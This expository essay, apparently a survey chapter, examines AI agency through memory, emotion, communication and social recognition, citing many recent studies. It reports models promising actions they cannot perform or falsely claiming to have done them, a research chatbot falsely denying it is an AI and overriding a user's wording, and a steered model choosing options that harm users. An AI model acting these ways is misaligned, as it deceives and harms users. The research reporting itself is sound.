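A language model's output depends only on its input, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as "memory-less between calls". A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one.

The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a window of 128,000 tokens. At about four characters per token, that is roughly half a million characters. Some newer models have longer windows, but an agent that works for days can fill those too.

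Developers have several ways around this limit. The software can replace older messages with a summary. The agent can write notes to a file or database that outlasts the session. It can also search stored material for passages relevant to the current task and add them to the window, a method called retrieval. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) points out that each method provides only part of what continuity requires. A stored note, for example, doesn't help if the agent doesn't retrieve it, or retrieves it without noticing that it contradicts something newer.

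Suppose a man asks an agent on Monday to arrange a dinner for twelve. He rejects a restaurant called the Swan because his father wouldn't be able to hear anyone there. The agent books another restaurant, saves a note of the details, and promises to check on Wednesday whether anyone has dropped out. The conversation is long, so the software summarizes the early part, keeping only the fact that he rejected the Swan. On Thursday he starts a new session and tells the agent two more guests are coming.

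| From Monday's session | Where it was | What happens to it by Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| The booking | The restaurant's system | It survives, even if the agent has no record of it |
| "Twelve people, 7 pm" | A saved note | It survives, but the number is now wrong |
| Permission to use the man's email | His account settings | It survives until he withdraws it |
| The reason for rejecting the Swan | The context window | It is gone, unless the software kept the full conversation and the agent retrieves the right part |
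| The promise to check on Wednesday | The context window | Nothing happened on Wednesday, unless the agent had also scheduled a task |

If the restaurant floods, the agent might propose another that is just as noisy. If it adds a note saying "fourteen people" and leaves the old note in place, a later search may return both. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reviews recent memory systems and concludes that none distinguishes a current preference from one that a newer preference has replaced.

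Lasting memory also preserves mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an outdated preference or a lapsed permission can determine what an agent does months later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that permissions need separate attention because lasting permission to act creates a different kind of risk from lasting memory. On Thursday, for example, the agent could still send emails in the man's name even if it had forgotten what he wanted them to say.

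The promise is a different kind of failure, because the agent may already have had no way to keep it when it made it on Monday. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often models make such promises, using 293 requests that invite one, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." With no tools and no information about whether they would run again, four small open-weight models promised something they couldn't do, or claimed to have done it already, in 45.9% of their responses. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies.

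Telling the small models that they run only when the user writes nearly halved their failures. It made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool, because the remaining problem was promising a reminder without setting one. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes made a promise without using the tool it needed to keep it. The percentages apply only to requests of this type, which Tang and colleagues found very rare in public records of chatbot conversations. They wrote just over half of the requests from templates.

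### Tests of long-term memory and temporal coherence

The generative agents project of Park and colleagues in 2023 was an influential early experiment with memory in language-model agents. Twenty-five simulated characters lived in a small town similar to the one in the game The Sims. Each kept a record of its experiences, drew general conclusions from them and planned its day. When the researchers removed memory, reflection or planning, people found the characters' behaviour less believable. This shows that memory contributes to perceived agency, but a character that people find less believable may be no less of an agent.

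More recent tests measure what agents get right. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes several that ask questions about long conversations, including LongMemEval, with histories of about 115,000 tokens, and BEAM, with up to 10 million. The paper adds a test in which the agent has to act on what it remembers. In the dinner example, the agent would have to change the booking as well as answer "fourteen" when someone asks about the guests.

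Giving a model the entire history is not always the best way to help it remember. *RPMem* (2026) tested a method that stores information about a user in trained parameters instead of text, so the information doesn't have to go back through the context window, as memory otherwise must. Across five language models, the method scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than giving the model either the full history or none of it, whichever worked better.

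PM-Bench tests prospective memory. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps, choosing everyday activities while it waits for the right moment to carry out 81 other tasks, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Some tasks change or are no longer needed by the time they fall due. Others depend on information that the agent sees only if it checks, for example, its email. The score, F1, penalises both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time:

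F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed tasks).

An agent that carried out six of ten tasks on time and also did two things it shouldn't have would score 12 ÷ (12 + 2 + 4), or 67%.

Liu and Gabriel compared eight models in eight set-ups. The best score was 65.1%, but they attribute it in one place to an agent based on GPT-5.4 and in another to a whole set-up, so the best single model's score is unclear. The best-scoring set-up let agents choose to receive regular prompts to check for new information. Keeping a to-do list came second, at 62.8%, with fewer wrong actions. Automatic prompts every 30 minutes worked best for tasks that depended on hidden information, but agents still completed only 15.8% of them. With these prompts, the agents also acted at the wrong time more often, which lowered the overall score to 57.8%. The main difficulty was therefore judging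 when to check and when to act, which a larger store of memories would not solve. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, and these may do better.

Temporal coherence, meaning consistency in memory, context and intent over time, is harder to measure. Lassiter and Bent describe a metric that calculates how often an agent correctly uses earlier information in the steps of a task that depend on it. The proposed targets are 95% for tasks of two or three steps, 85% for four to seven, and 70% for eight or more. Another metric represents a system's internal state as a list of numbers and tracks how far and how fast it moves from its starting point. A fast change is supposed to signal dangerous drift, but an agent's state might also change quickly because its user asked it to switch from English to French. Lassiter and Bent conclude that researchers still need benchmarks for state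 awareness and memory.

### Whether agency requires memory

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that a conversational agent must remain recognisably the same over a long interaction, and lists persistent memory and stable goals among the necessary conditions. This standard is sensible for a chatbot that someone consults every week about a long illness, but it is too strict as a condition of being an agent in conversation. The amnesic patient KC can't form lasting memories of the people he meets, but he is friendly and cooperative, and he converses well when someone else starts.

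The case for requiring a few seconds or minutes of memory is stronger. Anscombe's man at the pump has to remember what he is doing from one stroke to the next, or he couldn't explain why he is moving his arm. Most intentional actions take time, so they need at least this much memory. KC has this short-term memory but a purely reactive robot doesn't, which is a reason to regard the robot as an agent only in the minimal sense that applies to bacteria.

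Beyond that, memory extends what an agent can do but doesn't determine whether it is an agent. On Thursday, an AI agent that has lost Monday's conversation can still search for restaurants and book a table. But it can't continue Monday's work unless it gets the missing information from its notes, its software or its user.

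## Emotion and the recognition of emotion

Feeling an emotion, showing one and recognising one in someone else can each occur without the others, although lists of attributes often put all three under "emotion". A nurse may see that a patient is frightened, feel no fear herself, and smile to calm him, showing an emotion she may not feel.

Surveys of perceived agency treat emotion and the recognition of emotion differently. In the 2007 survey, feelings such as joy and fear were associated mainly with Experience, while emotion recognition was associated mainly with Agency. The Perceived Agency scale includes an item on showing emotions. Philosophers argue mostly about whether an agent must feel anything, whereas standard tests of AI measure whether it can recognise what people feel.

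### Whether choosing requires feeling

The argument that agency requires emotion starts from the idea that someone who cares about nothing has no reason to do one thing rather than another. A woman choosing between two jobs can work out that one pays better and the other is nearer her mother, but she can't tell from these facts which matters more. Her feelings seem to make the outcomes matter and to end her deliberation.

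The best-known evidence comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and colleagues, who studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. These patients have average intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which proposes that past rewards and losses become linked to bodily signals that then help people avoid bad options.

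Damasio's group tested the patients with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks and tries to make a profit. The table shows what the first ten cards of each deck are worth, using the payoffs in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

| Deck | Total won | Total lost | Cards with a loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
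| A | $1,000 | $1,250 | 5 | −$250 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,250 | 1 | −$250 |
| C | $500 | $250 | 5 | +$250 |
| D | $500 | $250 | 1 | +$250 |

Healthy players first preferred decks A and B, which pay more per card, but gradually moved to C and D. The patients kept choosing A and B. The researchers also measured changes in how well the players' skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* explains that the patients' skin responded to wins and losses, but did not come to respond differently before they chose from a bad deck than before they chose from a good one. They seemed to get no warning that they were about to lose money.

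Maia and McClelland argued in 2004 that healthy players don't need such a warning, because they soon know which decks are good. Damasio's group had asked players vague questions about what they knew. Maia and McClelland instead asked their own players to rate each deck and estimate its average result, and found that what the players knew matched their choices from early on. But they tested only healthy people and did not measure skin responses, so their results don't explain why the patients failed.

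Defenders of the hypothesis replied that emotion can guide conscious decisions too. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* similarly notes that the critics seem to assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If a player knows that deck B is bad and also feels uneasy about it, we can't tell from her choices whether the knowledge or the unease guided her.

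When Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data, they found support for neither side. Players drew from deck B 22 to 27 times on average and from deck A only about 14 times, although both decks lose the same amount. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players shortsightedly respond to how often they win or lose rather than to the long-run result. This explains the preference for B over A, but "shortsighted" seems too strong, because the players still took about 59 to 64 of their 100 cards from the two good decks.

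Another objection is that bodily responses have no important role in producing emotions, as *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues. Damasio described a squirrel that sees a cat, is jolted by its own bodily state, and runs. If the objection is right, the squirrel's brain could produce both the fear and the running without first sensing a racing heart. Emotion might therefore matter for decisions even if Damasio is wrong about how it works.

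This evidence bears on whether emotion helps people choose well, but it doesn't show that agency requires emotion. A patient who draws from deck B because he wants the $100 is acting for a reason, even if he would do better to choose another deck. The patients also still reacted to wins and losses, so they are not examples of agents without emotion.

Hooker defends the opposing view, that an agent must respond to reasons but need not feel anything. Davidson's account also allows this, since the favourable attitude behind an action can be a sense of duty. A man may file his tax return because he thinks he ought to, with no particular feeling about it. An agent does need to prefer some outcomes to others, but a chess program can do that by assigning them different numbers. Someone who thinks outcomes must matter to an agent in a stronger, felt sense needs a further argument.

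### Guilt and empathy

The case for emotion is stronger when it comes to moral agency. A man who feels guilty about breaking his neighbour's window is more likely to offer to pay for it, and empathy might have made him more careful in the first place.

The dispute between Véliz and Semler over psychopaths, who show little guilt or sympathy, depends on what else psychopaths lack. Suppose a psychopath cheats a widow out of her savings. If he can't understand why this is wrong, he is in some ways like the bear that steals food from campers. If he understands but doesn't care, he lacks a motive to behave well but is open to blame. In both cases he is an agent, since he planned the fraud and carried it out. His case can't settle whether a machine would need guilt, because a machine might have some means of restraining itself other than the emotions people normally rely on.

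### How well language models recognise emotion

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence partly with tests that have right and wrong answers. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times.

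| Test | What it asks | Average of six models | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | What someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone feels | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | What someone in a distressing situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | How to think about a setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | How to respond to another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

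Overall, the models averaged 81% and people 56%. The models led by 18 percentage points on both tests of understanding what someone feels, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, and by 26 to 30 points on the three tests of dealing with emotions. The human averages came from earlier studies of 112 to 200 people, many of them students. The researchers tested the models in December 2024 and January 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that GPT-4o exceeded typical human performance on the STEU.

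Three of the five tests are available online in full, so some of their questions may have been in the models' training data. However, ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. When 467 people took both versions, the new ones were about as difficult as the originals. Raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely match any original. Schlegel and colleagues therefore have good evidence that ChatGPT-4 had not merely memorised the answers.

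A high score shows that a model can often identify what people feel in situations described in writing. It doesn't show that the model can recognise emotion from a face or voice, because Schlegel and colleagues left out the part of the GECo that tests this. A user who types "I'm fine" after an argument gives a model much less information than a test question does.

*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) points out further limits of the STEU. The test asks which emotion fits but not whether a resulting action would help, includes no back-and-forth conversation, and reflects Western norms about showing emotion. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) distinguishes perception, cognition and interaction, and a model that does well in one may do badly in another.

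Memory can also interfere with emotional reasoning. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models information about the user, then tested them on the STEU and an adapted STEM. The information altered the models' emotional reasoning, even though the right answers did not depend on who was asking.

A high score on an emotion-recognition test doesn't show that a model feels anything, since a person can recognise homesickness in a friend without ever having felt it. Recognising emotion also isn't enough for agency. A program that only labels customers' emails as "angry" or "calm" recognises emotion in a limited sense, but it need not pursue any goal. Pursuing a goal doesn't require recognising emotion, as chess programs show.

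### Emotion directions inside language models

While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for texts about joy and subtract the average for texts about other emotions. The difference is a "direction" for joy. They can steer the model by adding this direction to its activations, or remove the direction to see what the model does without it.

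*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that these directions line up from unpleasant to pleasant in two openly available models, with correlations of up to .76 and .83. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models use separate mechanisms to detect that a text is emotional and to identify the emotion. Even small models detected emotion almost perfectly in texts without emotion words, but identifying the emotion was harder.

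Steering can change how a model interprets emotion. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), steering changed the emotion a model identified in 47% of pictures of people, but changed the gender it identified in only 2%. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model's writing towards joy or anger, and three raters who didn't know which text was which all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled swearing.

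Removing the directions has had smaller effects. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) had two small models classify tweets as positive or negative. Removing eight emotion directions lowered the models' accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount. On film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. The models therefore seem to rely only slightly on these directions for this task, and Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a specifically emotional mechanism.

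Effects on decisions are more relevant to agency. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models as they played strategic games in which they decided, for example, whether to cooperate with a partner or accept an unfair offer. Steering changed the models' choices, but the changes were often unstable and sometimes the opposite of what people do in the same emotional state.

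Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Iowa Gambling Task in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* To induce an emotion such as anger, they had each model imagine a scene that would provoke it, without naming the emotion or steering the model. An earlier study of people found that happy players' winnings rose sharply at the start, while sad players improved more gradually. The emotional scenes had no significant effect on the models on average, but in some settings anger made them less sensitive to penalties or led them to settle on a few decks too early.

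The models learned the task at about the same pace as people, although they have no body to send them warning signals. In one set-up, the software gave the model a written record of all its past results before each choice. Such a record is closer to the explicit knowledge Maia and McClelland described than to a gut feeling. The results show that a system can learn to avoid bad decks without somatic markers, though people may learn differently.

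*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a more dramatic effect. Steering a model along a "pain" direction made it choose harmful options over harmless ones, including options that harmed the user. Its factual knowledge was unaffected, as it answered 138 of 200 questions correctly with steering and 137 without. Steering also made the model choose relief less often, whereas pain normally makes an animal seek relief. The direction was also active in 140 conversations in which users insulted or dismissed the model. In 560 trials based on those conversations, the model without steering never chose the purely harmful option as its first response. A direction can therefore have different effects when researchers amplify it than it has in ordinary use.

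*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) gives another reason for caution. A model writing a ghost story has to represent fear, but the fear belongs to a character. Evidence that the model itself had an emotion would have to connect the state to the model's history. Such evidence might be a state that builds up as an agent repeatedly fails at a task and then changes how the agent approaches an unrelated one.

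Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe two things emotions do. They help a person interpret a situation, so that one person finds a job interview threatening and another finds it exciting. They also reorganise how the person responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross concluded from evidence about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had learned to represent emotion concepts, but that these did not reorganise its responses in this way.

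They don't require a body or conscious feeling. In their view, a crowd facing a common threat can have collective fear because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up. A language model could have emotions in the same way. Ho and colleagues' results for anger are limited evidence for this, since anger changed how some models responded to losses. But this happened only in some settings, and the angry scene was part of the models' prompt, so the effect may not have come from a lasting emotional state.

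### What people attribute to AI companions

People's beliefs about whether AI has emotions depend partly on how others describe it. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch no video or one of three videos under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines that predict text, as tools for certain tasks, or as companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the models have each of 40 mental capacities.

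| Group of capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. It mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but leaving these out didn't remove the overall effect. Even after watching the video, participants gave language models low ratings for emotional capacities.

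However, the label "emotional" is misleading. Chen and colleagues named the groups after seeing which ratings went together, and the emotional group included intentions, beliefs and free will. Remembering and reasoning were in the cognitive group. Participants who saw more emotion in a language model therefore also tended to see more of the capacities that philosophers associate with intentional action.

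The companion video had a similar effect nine months later on 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with the help of an imaginary AI system. They gave the same answer as the system about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched, so seeing more of a mind in AI did not make them noticeably more likely to rely on it.

Banks and Li studied whether seeing a mind in an AI makes it seem a better companion. They recruited 46 people in public places such as shopping venues and a museum. Half read that a chatbot named Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and half read that it only simulated social behaviour. Everyone then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes and rated two kinds of companionability: a sense of being in tune with Jackie and of mutual care, and whether Jackie could inspire or improve them.

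Reading that Jackie had a mind raised ratings of being in tune (p = .04, a medium-sized effect) but made no clear difference to ratings of inspiration (p = .57). Participants who already thought that AI in general could feel tended to rate Jackie higher for being in tune, while those who already thought it could think and plan tended to rate Jackie higher for inspiration. Each rating accounted for 11% or 12% of the variation in the corresponding belief, after allowing for the other kind of companionability.

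These results suggest that people may value an AI companion for its perceived agency as well as its perceived feelings. But the sample was small and the two kinds of companionability were closely related (r = .78), so the same division may not appear in a larger group. It is also unclear how far participants believed the descriptions. In their first impressions of Jackie, those who had read that it had a mind were no more likely than the others to describe it as having one.

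## Communication and being recognised as an agent by others

Communication concerns what a system does with language, while social recognition concerns how others treat the system, especially whether they treat it as an agent with standing to make claims and answer them. The people who chatted with the AI companion Jackie, for example, exchanged messages with it and also treated it as somebody to talk to. The two are connected because some uses of language, such as promising, seem to depend on other people taking the speaker seriously.

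### Programs that exchange messages

In the early 1990s, programs written by different people at different times often couldn't exchange information. In *Software Agents* (1994), Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel proposed writing programs as agents, meaning components that send one another messages in a shared, expressive language. Software components already sent messages, but the same message could mean different things to different components. "Open" might display a document in one and unlock a door in another. In an agent communication language, a message would mean the same thing whichever agent received it.

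According to *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995), Genesereth went so far as to suggest that using such a language correctly is both necessary and sufficient for being a software agent.

Communication doesn't seem sufficient for agency. Genesereth and Ketchpel accepted that an agent could be as simple as a subroutine, a short piece of code that another program calls. Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program with "a decidedly primitive communication language" would count as an agent. Bent excludes even basic chatbots because they only turn an input into an output and have no lasting effect on their environment, although they communicate far more flexibly than any program of 1994.

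Wooldridge and Jennings kept communication as a necessary condition in their weak notion of agency, citing Genesereth and Ketchpel for what they call "social ability". This makes sense for programs that have to cooperate, but it is too strong as a condition of agency in general. A castaway who builds a raft is acting even if she has nobody to talk to.

Finin and colleagues described a language, KQML, that separates a message's content from what the sender is doing with it. One program might assert that a part costs £40, while another might ask whether it does. They called these message types "performatives", a term from the philosophy of language. Designers of such languages often defined a message's meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions, so a program could correctly assert only what it believed. In 1998 Wooldridge, among others, objected that under this definition nobody could check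 whether a program was using the language properly, because nobody could establish what it believed, a difficulty that also arises with chatbots.

### Whether a chatbot can promise

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" is making a promise, not describing one. Asserting is also an act, because someone who tells you the shop is open takes on some responsibility for that being true. Philosophers call these speech acts.

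In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted over several weeks with a chatbot called Day. One of them, a historian, asked as she was signing off whether Day ever went offline because a user was inactive. Day said it didn't and added, "I'm just here whenever you want to chat again." If a friend told her this and then ignored her calls, she could fairly complain that he had let her down. Did Day make her a promise?

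One reason to doubt it is that Day may not have intended to do anything. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes a bare language model as predicting which words are likely to come next, and holds that this remains true after further training on people's ratings. A child, by contrast, learns to speak among people who share its world. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) adds that these models' output looks impressive partly because readers project meaning and intentions onto it. On this view, the historian might be reading into Day's words a promise that Day never made.

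But a missing intention can't be the whole explanation. A man who borrows £50 and promises to repay it has made a promise even if he never intends to keep it, which is why the lender can accuse him of breaking it. A promise needs a speaker who can take on an obligation, and Day was badly placed to do so. Its software reread the whole chat history before each session, so it could refer to what the historian had told it, but it would be there next time only if the researchers kept it running. A promise about something outside the speaker's control, such as a promise to a child that it won't rain, is defective.

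The promise might also belong to someone else. If a shop's chatbot offers a customer a refund, it is natural to treat the offer as the shop's, as if the shop had printed it on a notice. Day's remark could commit Yun and colleagues in the same way, although they had not written it and might have been surprised by it. This seems the best account of what most commercial chatbots do when they appear to make promises. It allows the words to have consequences without requiring the chatbot to be bound by them.

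Assertions raise the same question. Participants knew from the consent form that they would be chatting with an AI, but the researchers had instructed Day to present itself as human. When the historian asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day falsely denied being an AI. If anyone was trying to mislead her, it was more plausibly the researchers than Day.

None of this shows that a language model could never promise or assert anything. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against treating fluent style as evidence of agency, but says it is also a mistake to think that predicting the next word rules out any access to meaning. Current models can apply what they have learned to new cases and reason over several steps. If the AI agent arranging a dinner for twelve scheduled and carried out the check it had promised, it would do most of what people want from someone who makes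 a promise. Some philosophers and psychologists think it would still lack something, because nothing would be at stake for it.

### Language with something at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that exaggerated claims about language models rest on the unfounded assumptions that a language is a complete thing that a model can capture and that data can contain all of it. They see language as something people do together, with gestures, tones of voice and a shared history, and argue that a transcript preserves only part of it. In their view, linguistic agency requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, meaning that the speaker's continued existence is not guaranteed and depends partly on what the speaker does.

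Their account belongs to the same tradition as *Linguistic Bodies*, a 2018 book by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher. Chen and Chen (2026) explain in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* that the book treats an utterance as an act that changes what the people involved can do next and has a lasting effect on the speaker. For example, a teenager who insults his best friend may lose the friendship and may speak more carefully for years afterwards.

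Chen and Chen distinguish three things that a fluent chatbot can make hard to tell apart. Competence is the ability to recognise and produce language. Use is putting language to work in a task. Agency arises only when the consequences of speaking become part of what the speaker goes on to be and do. They turn Birhane and McGann's requirements into tests for artificial systems, and a system must pass all of them:

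- Embodiment requires a lasting body, which may be simulated, that limits what the system can do and bears the results.
- Linguistic participation requires the system and a partner to keep changing each other's behaviour through language or other signs.
- Precariousness requires that the system can deteriorate or fail, partly because of its own actions, and that this affects how it behaves.

A chatbot that stores nothing between conversations fails all three tests. One that keeps notes about its user can pass the test of participation, and Day probably would, but it has no body and nothing to lose. A robot that fetches objects on request has a body but doesn't take part in a continuing exchange. Chen and Chen also count a news recommender as participating in language because it chooses stories, tracks what people click and adjusts its choices, though this stretches the meaning of "language"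 a long way. Chen and Chen find six existing systems that pass all three tests. In one of them, four AI agents talk, threaten and trade while their power runs down, and any agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently.

Chen and Chen then built a simulated agent to see what each condition contributes. It starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall. In each encounter a partner makes a request, and the agent can refuse silently, refuse and ask for protection, answer and appeal for protection, or answer and propose protection as a fair exchange. At full health, the agent loses about 4 points in an unprotected encounter. It loses another 0.25 by asking for protection, or 1.75 by answering with a request for protection, but if the partner agrees to protect it, it keeps the 4 points. The same exposure does more damage as health falls.

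Some partners tended to protect an agent if it answered a polite request by appealing to them for help, or a businesslike request by offering an exchange. Other partners did the reverse. After 60 encounters, agents raised among these two groups had learned opposite ways of responding to the same requests. The practical significance of an expression therefore depended on the agent's past encounters.

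The most relevant experiment restored some agents' health after every encounter. Using the right expression still raised these agents' chance of protection by about 30 percentage points, and they still responded differently to polite and businesslike requests. But a good choice no longer left them healthier at the start of the next encounter. Chen and Chen conclude that lasting consequences contribute separately to linguistic agency.

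The result is less informative than it sounds, because restoring an agent's health necessarily removes any lasting effect on it. The experiment shows how to separate learning to use language from having something at stake, but the claim that the stakes turn language use into agency comes from the definition. Permanent consequences also made the agents' choices only slightly more dependent on their health, which changed about 1.6 percentage points more of those choices. The agents had four fixed actions and scripted partners, so they couldn't make a promise in one encounter and keep it in another.

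The embodied view is also difficult to apply to particular speech acts. A dying woman who promises to leave her piano to her niece has made a promise, although she won't live to see most of its consequences. Defenders can answer that she learned to promise during a life in which she could lose friends by breaking her word. That is a reasonable account of how people come to mean what they say, but it leaves open whether an artificial system could acquire the same ability in another way, perhaps from a user's corrections and a lasting record of its commitments.

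### Face and the robot that refuses an order

Jackson and Williams define a social agent as an agent that can perform social actions, which are actions that threaten or affirm someone's face, or public self-image. This approach is less demanding because it doesn't require a body, a goal or anything at stake. The theory is meant to fit the practice of robotics researchers, who were already calling many different machines "social agents".

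In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, "face" is the public self-image that people want to maintain. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of one's self-image and wants. Negative face is the wish to act freely and without imposition. Complimenting someone's cooking mainly supports their positive face, while asking them to cook for ten people threatens their negative face.

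Suppose a nurse orders a hospital robot to fetch a drug, and the robot replies, "No, you aren't authorised to have that." The refusal threatens her negative face by preventing her from getting on with her work. It also threatens her positive face, since it rejects something she wants and may suggest to anyone listening that she was breaking the rules. Brown and Levinson estimated the weight of such a threat as

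weight = social distance + the hearer's power over the speaker + degree of imposition.

The same refusal is therefore weightier if the nurse is in charge of the ward than if she is a trainee. The robot could soften it by apologising and offering to ask the pharmacist. Jackson and Williams accept that nobody can measure these quantities exactly, so the formula is more useful for comparing refusals than for scoring a single refusal.

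To be a social agent, the robot must meet Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for an agent as well as be able to affect someone's face. A payment terminal that flashes "card declined" in front of a queue can embarrass a customer, but if it can't change its state by itself or learn, Jackson and Williams would call it only a social actor. Like the email filter, the robot may meet the criteria for the nurse who uses it but not for a developer who knows the fixed procedures behind its learning.

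Jackson and Williams leave out goals and intentions because an ordinary user can't observe them. Someone who sees a robot pull a door handle may infer that it wants to get into the building, but it might just be programmed to pull handles. Under their theory, a robot's refusal therefore counts as a social action even if the robot has no reason for refusing, whereas Hooker's household robot had to have a reason for leaving the dishes.

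Face is also a very easy test for a communicating machine to pass. According to Jackson and Williams, addressing someone affirms her positive face a little, by treating her as worth addressing, and threatens her negative face a little, by taking up her time. Their best example of communication that hardly affects face is a self-driving car's turn signal, which the car would give even on an empty road. The theory therefore excludes few machines that talk, but it explains why refusing matters more than reporting the weather. For example, when a participant asked Day to call the man she was seeing her "partner", it overruled her about how to describe her own life and kept calling him her "boyfriend", on the grounds that "partner" felt too formal.

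### Whether recognition makes an agent

Face exists only among people who care what others think of them. A tradition in philosophy similarly holds that being an agent consists partly in being treated as one by others.

The main source for the idea of recognition is G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), which argues that a person becomes fully self-conscious only through the recognition of another self-conscious being. In Hegel's best-known passage, two people struggle for recognition and one becomes the other's servant. Recognition has to be mutual, because the master can't get what he wanted from the recognition of someone whose judgement he doesn't respect.

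Axel Honneth developed this into a theory of what people need from one another. Love supports their self-confidence, equal legal rights support their self-respect, and the esteem of others supports their sense that their abilities are valuable. A man whose opinions everyone ignores may stop making plans that depend on others listening to him.

Robert Brandom applies the idea to language. When people talk, they keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim. If I tell you the last train leaves at eleven, you can rely on it and blame me if you miss the train. I have this responsibility because we treat each other as people who can hold others to such commitments and be held to them. On this view, whether Day made the historian a promise depends partly on whether she and others could properly hold Day to it, and on whether Day could hold her to anything in return. Day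 did ask one participant for more when she gave curt answers, but making a demand shows little about whether Day could keep track of what she owed it.

Some robotics researchers have come to similar views. Jackson and Williams describe Pollini's theory that people and machines create social agency together, as people interpret a machine's behaviour and attribute intentions to it. Pollini thinks people can turn even dolls and axes into temporary social agents. Jackson and Williams also describe Alač's observations of a classroom robot, whose social side appeared in how people touched it, stood near it and referred to it as male or female.

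One objection to defining agency by recognition is that recognition can be mistaken. People sometimes treat a thing as an agent when it isn't one, as when a man swears at a printer. They can also fail to recognise an agent. Under the old English common law, a married woman could not generally make a binding contract in her own name. If she told a shopkeeper that she would pay on Friday, the law did not treat her promise as binding, even though she was perfectly able to decide to pay and to do it. Campaigners could call the law unjust because it ignored the agency married women already had. They would have had no grounds for this criticism if agency consisted only in recognition.

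The example also shows that the recognition view is partly right. The law deprived her of the power to bind herself by contract, and she got it only when others changed how they treated her. Recognition therefore seems to be part of having a certain standing, just as a banknote is money only because people accept it. It isn't part of the capacity to act, which she had all along. Honneth himself has argued that recognition should respond to qualities people already have, so it can be wrongly withheld or wrongly given.

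Treating a robot as an agent could give it a role, such as taking orders that a café will honour, without giving it goals or understanding. Jackson and Williams reject the idea that an axe could be a social agent, because it can't respond to what people do. Their theory has trouble with SnackBot, a robot that delivered snacks while a human operator chose its destinations and selected its remarks from a script. It was a social agent to its customers, but someone who knew about the operator would not count it as an agent in itself. A customer who thanked it for remembering an order was right that there was an agent to thank, but that agent was the operator, not the robot.

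### Who seemed to be in control of the conversation

Yun and colleagues studied how people divide agency between themselves and a chatbot named Day. The 22 participants, whose average age was 24, exchanged an average of 168 messages with Day. Before each session, one language model read the chat history and set goals for the conversation. Another wrote Day's replies. Depending on the date, Day either pursued a subject in depth, even when the participant tried to avoid it, or changed subjects readily and claimed to get bored.

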